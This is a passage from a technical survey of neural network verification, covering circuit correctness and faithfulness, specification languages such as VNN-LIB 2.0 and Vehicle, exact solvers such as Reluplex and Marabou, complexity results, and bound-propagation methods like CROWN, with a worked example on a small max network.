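samples without a failure. For R = ψ = 0.99, that is 459 samples. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) uses this formula to estimate the ranges of individual neurons. The resulting bounds are tighter than guaranteed ones, but they may be wrong with a small probability, and even when they are right they may fail on a small part of the region.

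### Correctness and faithfulness

All three claims compare the circuit with P, so they concern correctness. Faithfulness compares the circuit with the full model M. Somani states these as separate conditions and points out that a circuit chosen only because it agrees with P may not be the mechanism the unmodified model uses.

Someone who wants to know what the model does needs both. Suppose that on the same domain the circuit is always within a of P and within b of the model. For each input x, the triangle inequality gives

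|M(x) − P(x)| ≤ |M(x) − C(x)| + |C(x) − P(x)| ≤ b + a.

The model is therefore within a + b of P on the whole domain. If a is 0.05 and b is 0.1, the model's error is at most 0.15.

Neither premise is enough alone. Take a model with three neurons,

h(x, y) = ReLU(0.98x − y) + ReLU(y) − ReLU(x),

and let the circuit be the first two, with the third set to zero. The circuit is then identical to g and within 0.02 of the maximum. The model is not close to the maximum at all, since h(1, 0) = −0.02 and the right answer is 1. The third neuron, which the patch removed, cancels most of the circuit's output. Now let the circuit consist of all three neurons. It is perfectly faithful, with b = 0, but just as wrong as the model.

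The two-neuron circuit also shows that the bound a + b cannot be improved in general. The circuit differs from h by x, so b = 1. With a = 0.02, the transfer argument gives an error bound of 1.02, which equals the error of h at (1, 0).

The argument also requires C to be the same function in both premises, so both must use the same patch. In the network g, the first neuron with a zero patch is within 0.02 of ReLU(x − y). With the average patch of 0.5, the first neuron is within 0.5 of g. Combining these bounds would put g within 0.52 of ReLU(x − y), but the two differ by 1 at (0, 1). If the premises hold on different domains, the conclusion holds only where the domains overlap.

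When the output is a choice among tokens, if the circuit always makes the same choice as both P and the model, then the model always makes the same choice as P. If they agree on only some inputs, the bounds on disagreement add, as tolerances do. For example, if the circuit disagrees with P on at most 2% of inputs and with the model on at most 3%, both measured over the same distribution, then the model disagrees with P on at most 5%. This is because on any input where the model and P differ, the circuit must disagree with at least one of them.

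### Finite domains and enumeration

If the domain is a finite list, running the circuit and P on every item settles whether they agree. When the list is small and the specification requires only agreement, a solver adds nothing to this test. For Somani's smallest model, which has 128 inputs per task, the solver's result is mainly a check on the extraction and encoding of the circuit.

Somani also uses the solver to check two other properties. The first is that each edge of the circuit is necessary, meaning that removing it changes the answer for at least one input. This could also be checked by running the circuit on all 128 inputs with each edge removed in turn. The second is that the answer stays the same under every small change to the final vector in the residual stream. There are infinitely many such changes, so covering them all requires a mathematical argument.

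Finite domains can also be far too large to enumerate. The Luhn checksum, which catches mistyped payment card numbers, is defined on 10¹⁶ strings of 16 digits. Checking them all at a billion per second would take almost four months. Bhattacharjee and colleagues instead used the structure of their network. Each digit adds between 0 and 9 to a total, so only 145 totals are possible, and a dynamic program covered all of them in a tenth of a second. They proved another network correct on all 9⁸¹ filled Sudoku grids by checking a pattern in its weights and adding a counting argument. For a network that detects check on a chessboard, they used a general-purpose solver, which took about a minute. The shortest-path proof uses induction to cover an infinite domain, graphs of every size.

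With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of 20 tokens. A proof by enumeration can cover only a tiny fraction of them, and someone has to choose which ones.

### When nobody can write the reference program

Albarghouthi raises the more serious objection that nobody can write P for most of what language models do. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe this as a chicken-and-egg problem in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, because the difficulty of writing a precise definition is the reason for using machine learning. The specification may also lack a domain, since the set of inputs a network will meet in use usually has no mathematical definition, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* notes.

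A circuit can still be checked for faithfulness in such cases, because the full model serves as the reference, but the full model may be wrong. Researchers have proposed two main kinds of substitute for P.

*Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) specifies inputs by their activation pattern, because inputs of the same class tend to switch the same neurons on and off. The pattern for each digit consists of the neurons that are active for at least 99% of its training images and those that are inactive for at least 99%. The verifier then tries to prove that the network labels every input with this pattern as that digit. It succeeded for the digit 1, and 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1 follow the pattern. Balls around the training images cover none of the test images, because images of the same digit are much further apart than the largest radius that verifiers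 can handle.

The 99% threshold is a compromise. When a neuron had to behave the same way in all the training images, fewer neurons qualified and the pattern covered 1,124 of the test images, but for any two digits, some inputs followed both patterns. At 90%, the pattern for the digit 5 covered only 24 of 892 test images. Results on colour photographs were mixed. For the largest perturbation tested, adding a pattern made it possible to prove robustness against one wrong class for at most three of seven images.

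Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) removed neurons that were unnecessary for the proof from the patterns. In one slice of the ACAS Xu input space, this raised coverage of the "weak left" region from 26% to 32%. The approach also produced patterns for the image classifier VGG-19, but verifying them was impractical.

*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025), a related tool, trains a decision tree to predict the network's output from the activations in one layer, and each path through the tree becomes a candidate rule. One rule for the digit 2 made no mistakes on the training data. On test data it covered 18% of the relevant cases and was right about 95% of the time. If the verifier cannot prove a rule, the tool shrinks the region and tries again, eventually with a single input. That last attempt always succeeds, but it proves no more than running the network once. *AutoSpec* (2024) also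 generates specifications from data, because writing them by hand is laborious and error-prone.

The main weakness of these methods is that the network's own neurons define the region. A proof shows that the network outputs "1" whenever the pattern for 1 is present, but not that all such inputs really are ones. That is checked only on labelled images, and even there the pattern and the label can disagree. Geng and colleagues show a test image labelled 7 that the verified pattern assigns to 1. The pattern also cannot serve as a definition for another network, whose neurons will be different.

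**Networks inside specifications.** The other proposal is to use a second network for the part of a specification that nobody can define. In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) give the example of a car that must brake at a stop sign. They would train a separate network to detect stop signs, then verify that for every image, if the detector outputs "yes", the controller outputs "decelerate". A verifier can handle the two networks together as one large verification problem.

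The experiments included 2,200 verification tasks on very small networks, with at most three hidden layers of 35 neurons. For handwritten digits, the tool found a counterexample in every task except one that timed out. For traffic signs, it proved the simplest property, that the main network outputs a class whenever the detector recognises it. Two other properties failed every time, including one that required two networks with potentially different architectures to agree within a small error.

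A proof of this kind is only as reliable as the detector. Any controller would satisfy the rule if the detector never recognised a stop sign. If both networks had learned the same mistake, the proof would still succeed, so Xie and colleagues recommend training the detector on different data and preferably giving it a different architecture. A counterexample is also hard to interpret, because either network may be wrong.

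### Languages for writing specifications

Anyone who can write P still has to translate it into a form that a verifier accepts. Most verifiers use VNN-LIB, a format for queries about a network that is stored in a separate file. Version 1.0 could refer to only one network, had no formal definition, and did not specify whether numbers were exact reals or the rounded numbers that computers use. Solvers ended up with incompatible variants. Matthew Daggitt announced version 2.0 on the vnn-list mailing list in December 2025. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) sets out the theory behind the new version, including a precise meaning for every query, and formalises the standard in the proof assistant Agda.

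A query uses the negative form, so it describes a counterexample. The language has addition, subtraction, multiplication, comparisons, "and" and "or", but no maximum function, so the user has to write max(x, y) by cases. For g, leaving out the line with the version number, the query is:

```
(declare-network g
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Z real [1]))

(assert (and (>= X[0] 0.0) (<= X[0] 1.0)
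             (>= X[1] 0.0) (<= X[1] 1.0)))

(assert (or (and (> Z[0] (+ X[0] 0.05))
                 (> Z[0] (+ X[1] 0.05)))
            (> X[0] (+ Z[0] 0.05))
            (> X[1] (+ Z[0] 0.05))))
```

The first assertion states the domain. The second describes an error, in which the output is either too high (more than 0.05 above both inputs) or too low (more than 0.05 below at least one input). The word "real" lets the solver ignore rounding.

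Version 2.0 also allows several networks in one query. Previously, users had to build a product network. A user can now declare that two networks are the same, which is useful for monotonicity and global robustness, or that they have the same structure but different weights, which is useful for comparing a network with a compressed copy. The solver can then reuse what it has deduced about one network for the other. Users can also specify faithfulness this way, by including the model and the patched circuit in one query and having the solver search for an input on which their outputs differ by more than b.

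Another addition lets a query refer to values inside a network, but not patch them. Asserting that the second neuron of g equals zero restricts the query to inputs where that neuron is zero, which are those with y = 0. Zero ablation sets the neuron to zero on the whole square, so the user has to build the patched circuit as a separate network.

*Vehicle* (2024) describes a higher-level language. Users declare a network by its type, including the sizes of its inputs and outputs, and can write "for all" directly instead of negating the property by hand. They can also define functions, so they could define the maximum once and state the property of g almost as it appears in mathematics. Vehicle uses one specification to generate queries for a verifier, an objective for training the network, and a statement that a proof assistant can use in a larger proof.

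Vehicle's specifications can also use real-world quantities, such as a position in metres, together with the function that converts them into the network's inputs. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* calls the difference between these quantities and the network's inputs the embedding gap. It gives the example of a yes-or-no input that the network receives as 1 or 0. Verification takes much more computation as the number of separately listed values grows, so people usually allow the whole interval from 0 to 1. The verifier may then return a meaningless counterexample at 0.97, which is neither yes nor no.

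The paper divides the proof into three steps. The first is to prove that the network satisfies a condition on its numerical inputs and outputs. The second is to prove that any network satisfying this condition also has the intended property once the conversions are added at both ends. The third is to prove that any component with the intended property makes the larger program behave correctly. Only the first step needs a neural network verifier.

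This is part of a broader argument that specification is a programming-language problem. Researchers have concentrated on faster algorithms and left users to write properties in a format so basic that one line of mathematics about an image classifier can become a couple of thousand lines. Training and verification often use separate versions of a property, with no guarantee that they match. The paper argues for a single language with a precise meaning, from which compilers would produce everything else. It lists five features that such a system needs, including support for the embedding gap and proofs that an independent program can check, and reports that no existing tool was found with all five.

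A better specification language could prevent mistakes in writing a specification, such as the overly strict monotonicity condition in Boetius and Leue, but it would not help where nobody can write P at all.

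## Exact verification of piecewise-linear networks

A finite calculation can prove that g meets its specification at infinitely many points, because g is linear on each of finitely many regions. Each region is defined by linear inequalities, since "this neuron is active" means that its input is at least zero. Maximizing or minimizing a linear function subject to linear inequalities is a linear program, which standard algorithms solve exactly and quickly. If the region is bounded, an optimum lies at one of its corners, so small cases can be done by hand.

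### A proof for the running example

On the unit square y is never negative, so g(x, y) = ReLU(0.98x − y) + y. The reference program is max(x, y) = ReLU(x − y) + y. Subtracting one from the other removes y and leaves

g(x, y) − max(x, y) = ReLU(p) − ReLU(q), where p = 0.98x − y and q = x − y.

There are two neurons left and four combinations of signs:

| p | q | Corners of the region | Difference | Values at the corners |
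|---|---|---|---|---|
| ≥ 0 | ≥ 0 | (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 0.98) | p − q = −0.02x | 0, −0.02, −0.02 |
| ≤ 0 | ≥ 0 | (0, 0), (1, 0.98), (1, 1) | −q = y − x | 0, −0.02, 0 |
| ≤ 0 | ≤ 0 | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| ≥ 0 | ≤ 0 | (0, 0) only | 0 | 0 |

The last combination needs y to be at least x and at most 0.98x, which is possible only at the origin.

The difference therefore always lies between −0.02 and 0. This proves that g meets the specification, which allows an error of 0.05. It also shows that g never returns too much and that its worst error is exactly 0.02, which occurs at (1, 0).

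The same procedure works for any ReLU network and any piecewise-linear reference program, but n neurons have 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive states. For an ACAS Xu network, which has 300 neurons, the procedure would have to solve about 2 × 10⁹⁰ linear programs. Practical methods differ mainly in how they avoid solving most of them.

### SMT solving: Reluplex and Marabou

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver decides whether a set of constraints has a solution. It combines a search over true-or-false choices with a specialised procedure for one area of mathematics, here linear arithmetic. For a network, the constraints describe a counterexample to the property being checked, so the property holds if they have no solution.

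The obvious encoding presents each ReLU as a choice between "active" and "inactive", and the solver goes through the combinations. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) avoids this by extending the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. Simplex keeps a current value for every variable. When a value is outside its bounds, the algorithm moves it back and adjusts other variables so that the linear equations still hold. Reluplex gives each neuron two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and temporarily allows the output to differ from the ReLU of the input.

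A small example from the paper is a network with two neurons that computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals x when x is between 0 and 1. The query is to find an x in that range for which the output is at least 0.5.

1. Every variable starts at 0. The output is too low, so it moves to 0.5.
2. The output is the sum of the two neurons' outputs, so the output of ReLU(x) also moves to 0.5.
3. The input of that neuron is still 0, which contradicts its output. The input moves to 0.5.
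4. That input is x itself, so x becomes 0.5. The other neuron's input becomes −0.5, and its output is correctly 0.

All constraints now hold, and x = 0.5 is a solution. The algorithm found it without splitting any neuron into active and inactive cases. Reluplex makes such a split only after it has repaired the same neuron five times.

When no solution exists, some splitting is usually necessary, but often much less than the full enumeration. Suppose the solver looks for a point where g is more than 0.05 too low, so that ReLU(q) − ReLU(p) > 0.05. It splits on q:

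- If q is inactive, ReLU(q) is 0 and the left side cannot be positive.
- If q is active, ReLU(q) is q. Since ReLU(p) is never less than p, the left side is at most q − p = 0.02x, which is at most 0.02.

Both cases are contradictory, and there was no need to split on p.

In the experiments on ACAS Xu, splitting on about 10% of the neurons often settled all the others, because each split tightens the bounds on other variables. Reluplex proved the rule about distant and much slower intruders for 41 of the 45 networks and timed out on the other four. The 41 proofs took about 110 hours and 1.5 million splits in total, but the deepest chain of nested splits averaged only 47. On another property, Reluplex found an input where a network was inconsistent with the lookup table it was meant to replace. On eight simple queries that all had solutions, the general-purpose SMT solvers CVC4 and Z3 found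 none within four hours each, while Reluplex solved every query in at most 93 seconds.

Marabou began as a reimplementation of Reluplex. Its second version, which Wu, Isac and colleagues (2024) describe in *Marabou 2.0*, by default uses a new procedure instead of the repair procedure. The new procedure adds up how far all the neurons are from satisfying their ReLU constraints and tries to reduce this total to zero, which would give a solution. If it gets stuck, the solver splits on the neuron it estimates to have the largest effect on the total. After every split, Marabou also recomputes bounds through the whole network. In a test on 745 problems from earlier applications, version 2.0 was at least ten times faster than an early version on 263 of them, and its median peak memory use was 57 megabytes, compared with 604 for the early version.

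### Mixed-integer programming

The choice between active and inactive can also be a variable. Let t be a neuron's input, with known bounds l ≤ t ≤ u, and let z be its output. If l is at least zero, the neuron is always active and z = t. If u is at most zero, it is always inactive and z = 0. Only an unstable neuron, whose input can have either sign, needs an extra variable a, which must be 0 or 1. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, use four inequalities:

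- z ≥ 0
- z ≥ t
- z ≤ u·a
- z ≤ t − l(1 − a)

With a = 0, the first and third inequalities force z to be 0, and the second then requires t ≤ 0. The fourth becomes z ≤ t − l, which already holds. With a = 1, the second and fourth force z to equal t, and the first then requires t ≥ 0. The third becomes z ≤ u, which also already holds. So the inequalities have the same solutions as z = ReLU(t).

In the example, p ranges from −1 to 0.98 and q from −1 to 1, so each needs a binary variable. ReLU(y) needs none because y is never negative. A mixed-integer solver can then find the minimum and maximum of ReLU(p) − ReLU(q), which are −0.02 and 0. This gives the worst error, whereas a yes-or-no query only shows whether the error exceeds a chosen tolerance. *Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks* (2020) shows how to extend other families of verifiers to this kind of optimisation.

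Tjeng and colleagues also give an encoding for the maximum of several numbers, with one binary variable for each number that could be the largest. The encoding is useful for reference programs as well as networks. These encodings need finite bounds l and u, so the domain has to be bounded.

Tight bounds matter a great deal, because they reduce the number of unstable neurons. Calculating them takes time, so the method starts with a cheap estimate and moves to a slower one only if the neuron's sign is still undecided. These are averages from the experiments on handwritten digits, where each pixel could change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1:

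| Network | ReLU neurons | Unstable neurons | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional, trained to be easy to certify | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s |
| Small convolutional, trained to be easy to certify | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s |
| Small convolutional, trained on adversarial examples | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s |
| Fully connected, trained on adversarial examples | 400 | 55 | 3.7 s |

The two small convolutional networks have the same architecture, but one took almost forty times as long to verify as the other. The slower one also took longer than a network with ten times as many neurons. The number of unstable neurons explains these times much better than the total number of neurons, although the number of classes that the verifier can rule out in advance also matters.

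### Regions and exact reachable sets

The third approach calculates the exact set of outputs the network can produce over the whole input domain. Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2017), in *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations*, start with one or more polyhedra of inputs. Multiplying by weights and adding biases turns each polyhedron into another polyhedron. The ReLU step then cuts it along the surfaces where a neuron's input is zero and, within each piece, sets the negative coordinates to zero. A layer of n neurons can cut one polyhedron into as many as 2ⁿ pieces, though many of these may be empty. The property holds if none of the final pieces overlaps the set of forbidden outputs.

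For the comparison of g with the maximum, the first step maps the unit square onto a parallelogram of pairs (p, q) with corners (0, 0), (0.98, 1), (−0.02, 0) and (−1, −1). The ReLU step leaves the part where both coordinates are positive unchanged, flattens the thin part where only q is positive onto an axis, and sends the rest to the origin. The result is a triangle with corners (0, 0), (0.98, 1) and (0, 0.02). Subtracting the second coordinate from the first at each corner gives 0, −0.02 and −0.02, so the exact set of differences is again the interval from −0.02 to 0.

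A functional specification relates each output to its input, so the method has to track which inputs produce which outputs. Computing only the set of outputs of g would not have been enough, because that set is the whole interval from 0 to 1, and the maximum and the minimum have the same set of outputs.

A star set consists of all points c + Gα, where c is a fixed centre, G is a matrix, and the coefficients α satisfy linear inequalities. A linear layer changes only c and G, and splitting the set at a ReLU adds an inequality on α to each piece. The coefficients still identify the original input. Liu and colleagues note that applying a linear map to a star set also takes less computation than applying it to a polyhedron stored as a list of inequalities.

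Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues (2021) use star sets to compare two networks in *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks*. They push the domain through the first network, take the inputs that belong to each resulting piece, and push those through the second. On each final piece, both outputs are linear functions of the same α, so a linear program finds the largest difference. If the networks are similar, their neurons switch in almost the same places, which leaves very small regions between the boundaries, like the sliver between y = 0.98x and y = x in the example. Teuber and colleagues warn that linear-programming software can behave badly on such regions.

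### How hard the problem is

It is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that satisfies one set of linear inequalities and produces an output that satisfies another. A computer can check a proposed solution quickly, but every known algorithm for the problem takes exponential time in the worst case. Verification means proving that no such input exists, which is the complementary, coNP-complete problem.

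In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) found flaws in both halves of the NP-completeness proof that Katz and colleagues published with Reluplex. The first half, meant to show that solutions are easy to check, used the input itself as the evidence without showing that its digits could be kept short. Sälzer and Lange instead use the list of active and inactive neurons, which leaves a linear program. The second half translates logical formulas into networks and needs inputs that act as true or false, but the original device for keeping inputs close to 0 or 1 also accepted values in between.

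The repaired construction shows how simple a hard network can be. Take a formula with n variables, made of clauses such as "A or B or not C", all of which must be true. Each variable becomes an input xᵢ between 0 and 1, and the network computes

N(x) = Σᵢ |xᵢ − ½| − Σ ReLU(1 − s),

where the second sum has one term for each clause. For this clause, s = a + b + (1 − c). An absolute value takes two ReLU neurons. The first sum reaches its maximum of n/2 only when every input is exactly 0 or 1. A clause then subtracts 0 if it is true and 1 if it is false. The output therefore reaches n/2 exactly when some assignment makes the whole formula true, and proving that N(x) stays below n/2 amounts to proving that the formula has no solution.

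This network has one hidden layer and one output, and the specification bounds only individual variables. Sälzer and Lange also prove hardness for deeper networks whose weights and biases take only three values (one negative, zero and one positive). But the problem takes polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons has a fixed limit.

Exact verification is also easier when a network has few inputs. In a single layer with two inputs, each of the n neurons switches on or off along a line, and these lines divide the plane into at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 regions. For 300 neurons that is 45,151 regions, far fewer than the 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off states. This advantage disappears as inputs are added. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that the running time of simple enumeration scales with input dimension essentially as well as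 any algorithm's can.

Comparing two networks is no easier in the worst case. Teuber and colleagues prove that finding an input where two ReLU networks differ by at least ε is NP-complete, so proving that they always agree within ε is coNP-complete. The same result applies when one of the two networks is a reference program written as a ReLU network.

Checking a claim about a fraction of inputs is a counting problem, at least when finitely many inputs violate the property. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) proves that counting the violating inputs is #P-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem of counting solutions that are easy to check. In the construction above, each assignment that satisfies the formula corresponds to exactly one input with N(x) = n/2, so counting those inputs also counts the satisfying assignments. Counting is at least as hard as verification, because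 a count of zero proves the property. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an approximate method that is much faster but gives only a probabilistic bound.

### Why whole domains cost more than small balls

With k unstable neurons, there are up to 2ᵏ cases, and k depends on the domain. On the unit square, p and q can each have either sign, so both neurons are unstable. In the ball of radius 0.05 around (0.8, 0.3), p is at least 0.385 and q is at least 0.4, so both neurons are stable and one linear program is enough.

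In the local robustness tests of Katz and colleagues, proof time rose with the radius of the ball around the input. For one input to an ACAS Xu network, the proof took 6 seconds at a radius of 0.01, 1,331 seconds at 0.05 and 14,560 seconds at 0.1, about 2,400 times as long as at 0.01. Proving global robustness requires two copies of the network and a large domain, and Reluplex could do it only for small networks.

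Tjeng and colleagues tested the role of bounds more directly by calculating the bounds on each neuron for all possible images instead of just those in the ball, while still verifying the network only within the ball. The average time to solve the main problem rose from 0.08 to 56 seconds, and the solver explored about 650 cases per image instead of two. With a specification that covered all images, the solver would also lose the benefit of searching only within a small ball.

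Circuits can be easier to verify exactly than the models they come from because they can be much smaller. A proof of correctness has to handle only the unstable neurons in the circuit and the reference program, but a proof of faithfulness also has to handle those in the full model.

### What does not fit in a transformer

These methods apply to much of a transformer. The embedding, the unembedding and the addition of each component's output to the residual stream are linear, and an MLP with ReLU neurons is piecewise linear. The exceptions are softmax, layer normalisation and the products in attention.

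When a network contains these operations, fixing every ReLU as active or inactive no longer leaves a linear program, and splitting into more cases does not make it linear. Even the product xy is not linear on any region of the unit square, however small. A solver can bound a curve between straight lines, but it may then fail to prove a true property. Wu and colleagues report that Marabou's mixed-integer encoding can represent piecewise-linear functions exactly but only approximates other nonlinear ones. Marabou's separate mode for refining such approximations covered only sigmoid and tanh. Using an exact method on a transformer requires either changing the model, as Somani does, or holding the attention weights and normalisation factors fixed, in which case the proof applies only to the frozen version.

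## Relaxations and branch-and-bound

Exact methods are slow because they go through many cases. A relaxation postpones this case analysis by replacing each ReLU with simpler constraints that allow every true input-output pair, along with some false ones. Any bound that follows from these constraints also holds for the network, though it may be wider than necessary. If the bound is too wide to prove the property, the verifier splits the problem and bounds each part separately. The leading tools now use this method, called branch-and-bound.

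The four-case proof of the running example gives a result to compare with. It concerned the difference between g and the maximum,

d(x, y) = ReLU(p) − ReLU(q), where p = 0.98x − y and q = x − y,

and showed that d lies between −0.02 and 0 on the unit square. The specification allows any value between −0.05 and 0.05.

### Intervals

The simplest relaxation keeps only a lowest and a highest possible value for each number. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, give the rule for a linear layer Wv + b whose inputs lie between l and u. Its outputs lie between

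W(l + u)/2 + b − |W|(u − l)/2 and W(l + u)/2 + b + |W|(u − l)/2,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU turns the range from l to u into the range from ReLU(l) to ReLU(u). The method is known as interval bound propagation.

In the example, x and y both have midpoint 0.5 and half-width 0.5. The midpoint of p is 0.49 − 0.5 = −0.01 and its half-width is 0.49 + 0.5 = 0.99, so p ranges from −1 to 0.98. In the same way, q ranges from −1 to 1. After the ReLUs, the first term lies between 0 and 0.98 and the second between 0 and 1. Subtracting gives

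0 − 1 = −1 ≤ d ≤ 0.98 − 0 = 0.98.

Reaching −1 would require p = 0 and q = 1 at the same input, but q equals 1 only at (1, 0), where p is 0.98. Intervals contain no information about how p and q depend on the same x and y.

### The triangle relaxation

The triangle relaxation keeps x and y as variables and relaxes only the ReLUs. For an unstable neuron with input t between l and u, the output z has to satisfy

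z ≥ 0, z ≥ t, and z ≤ u(t − l)/(u − l).

These inequalities describe a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), the smallest convex set that contains the graph of the ReLU. Letting the binary variable in the mixed-integer encoding take any value between 0 and 1 gives the same triangle. Since all the constraints are linear, a linear program finds the smallest and largest values of d that they allow.

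The upper sides of the two triangles are 0.98(p + 1)/1.98 for ReLU(p) and (q + 1)/2 for ReLU(q). To make d as small as possible, the program takes the lowest allowed value of the first term and the highest allowed value of the second, which gives

max(0, p) − (q + 1)/2.

The minimum is at (1, 0.98), where p = 0 and q = 0.02, so d ≥ −1.02/2 = −0.51. For the upper bound, it maximises

0.98(p + 1)/1.98 − max(0, q).

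The maximum is at (0, 0), where p and q are both zero, so d ≤ 0.98/1.98 ≈ 0.495.

The new range is about half as wide as the interval range but still about ten times too wide to prove the specification. At (1, 0.98), the true value of ReLU(q) is 0.02, but the triangle relaxation allows anything up to 0.51.

### Linear bounds carried back to the input

Solving a linear program for every neuron in a large network takes too long. DeepPoly and CROWN, two methods that Baader and colleagues describe as mathematically identical, use just one line below each ReLU and one above it:

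λt ≤ ReLU(t) ≤ u(t − l)/(u − l).

The slope λ of the lower line is typically 0 or 1, depending on l and u. To find a lower bound on the network's output, the method starts at the last layer and works backwards. It replaces each positively weighted neuron with its lower line and each negatively weighted neuron with its upper line. This leaves a linear expression in the previous layer, and the method repeats the step until only the network's inputs are left. The minimum of a linear expression A·x + c over a box with centre x̂ and half-widths ε is A·x̂ − |A|·ε + c.

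In the example, ReLU(p) has weight 1 and ReLU(q) has weight −1, so

d ≥ λ(0.98x − y) − (x − y + 1)/2 = (0.98λ − 0.5)x + (0.5 − λ)y − 0.5.

The minimum is −1 both for λ = 0, at (1, 0), and for λ = 1, at (0, 1), so neither choice improves on the interval bound. With λ = 0.5, y drops out and the expression becomes −0.01x − 0.5, whose minimum is −0.51, the same bound the linear program gives.

Any slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower line, so a verifier can search for slopes that give tighter bounds. α-CROWN does this by gradient ascent. The search can stop at any time because even a poor slope gives a valid bound. For the upper bound on d, a slope of 0.49 for ReLU(q) gives 0.495, which again matches the linear program's bound.

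α-CROWN optimises the bounds on hidden neurons as well as those on the output. This matters because l and u determine the upper line. If the range of a neuron's input is too wide, every bound that depends on that neuron suffers. The calculations consist mostly of multiplying matrices, which graphics processors (GPUs) do quickly, and a GPU can work on many subproblems at once.

### Splitting on a neuron

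We can now split the example on the sign of p and recompute the range of q in each half, which is easier if we write q as p + 0.02x.

- **If p ≥ 0**, then ReLU(p) = p. Since q is at least as large as p, it is also non-negative, so ReLU(q) = q. The difference is p − q = −0.02x, which lies between −0.02 and 0.
- **If p ≤ 0**, then ReLU(p) = 0. Now q is at most 0.02, so ReLU(q) lies between 0 and 0.02. The difference again lies between −0.02 and 0.

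Two cases give the exact answer, whereas the full enumeration needed four. In the second case, q is still unstable, but its range is now so small that even intervals are good enough.

The improvement in the lower bound comes entirely from recomputing the range of q. With the old range, −1 to 1, the upper line for ReLU(q) would still be (q + 1)/2. The point (1, 0.98) lies on the boundary between the two halves, so it belongs to both, and the relaxation would still allow d = −0.51 there. The split would then have doubled the work without improving the lower bound.

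A linear bound method also needs a way to use the condition p ≤ 0, since the part of the square that satisfies it is not a box. β-CROWN adds βp to the lower bound, with a multiplier β ≥ 0. Wherever p ≤ 0, βp is zero or negative, so the bound stays valid and the verifier can minimise it over the whole square. With the old range for q, the bound in this half is d ≥ −(q + 1)/2, whose minimum over the square is −1, at (1, 0), a point outside this half. Adding βp with β = 0.5 changes the bound to −0.01x − 0.5 and raises its minimum to −0.51.

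Verifiers can split on inputs instead, by cutting the input box in two. This works well when a network has few inputs, as ACAS Xu does. It would be inefficient in the example, because the neuron with input q stays unstable in every box that the line y = x passes through, and these boxes would have to become small before the bounds were tight enough. For images, which have thousands of inputs, tools usually split on neurons. Either way, the number of subproblems can grow exponentially, so verifiers try to settle each one as early as possible.

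### Recomputing hidden bounds cheaply

β-CROWN could in principle also use the split constraints to tighten the bounds on hidden neurons. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025) explain in *Clip-and-Verify* that implementations had avoided this because hidden neurons usually outnumber outputs by several orders of magnitude and there may be millions of subproblems. Existing tools computed the hidden bounds once at the start and then improved only the final layer, which is why the example stayed at −0.51.

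Their first method, complete clipping, recalculates the bounds on selected hidden neurons. For a box and a single linear constraint, they prove that the best multiplier can be found exactly by sorting a short list of candidates, the values of β at which some coefficient changes sign. Take the upper bound on q when p ≤ 0. For any β ≥ 0, q is at most

q − βp = (1 − 0.98β)x + (β − 1)y.

The coefficients change sign at β = 1 and β = 1/0.98 ≈ 1.0204. The first value gives an upper bound of 0.02 and the second about 0.0204, so β = 1 is best, and 0.02 is the exact maximum. With several constraints, the method adjusts one multiplier at a time. Zhou and colleagues compared this with the commercial solver Gurobi, limited to ten iterations per problem. Gurobi took 2.47 seconds per round and their method took 0.0028 seconds, with similar accuracy.

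Relaxed clipping takes even less computation. It shrinks the input box as far as the constraint allows and evaluates the stored linear bounds on the smaller box. In one network with about 6,000 hidden neurons, this took 0.3 seconds per subproblem, compared with 10 seconds for recalculating all the bounds. How much it helps depends on the shape of the region. In the example, the region p ≤ 0 touches all four sides of the square, so the box doesn't shrink. For p ≥ 0, the box loses only the strip where y is above 0.98.

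The constraints can also come from the output. A linear bound that fails to prove a property on a whole box often proves it on part of the box, so the verifier can clip that part away before the next split. Zhou and colleagues tested this on three benchmarks with input splitting. The table gives the number of subproblems and the total time for the properties proved.

| Benchmark | α,β-CROWN without clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
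|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC (stability of a controller) | 142 million, 115 s | 92 million, 99 s | 5.3 million, 84 s |
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million, 281 s | 3.1 million, 151 s | 1.5 million, 169 s |
| NN4Sys (networks in computer systems) | 4.4 million, 1,581 s | 2.7 million, 1,194 s | 2.1 million, 2,846 s |

The times in the first column come from the 2024 competition, so it is fairer to compare the numbers of subproblems. Complete clipping always produced the fewest subproblems, but on NN4Sys it took more than twice as long as relaxed clipping. Clipping led to only one additional proof, for ACAS Xu.

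The gains were clearer on harder problems. One task was to prove that a neural controller keeps a simulated quadrotor stable over a large range of states. α,β-CROWN had not finished after three days without clipping, but with complete clipping it finished in about 22 hours, after 1.1 billion subproblems. On a version with a larger range, only complete clipping finished within the limit, in 29 hours.

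### The convex barrier

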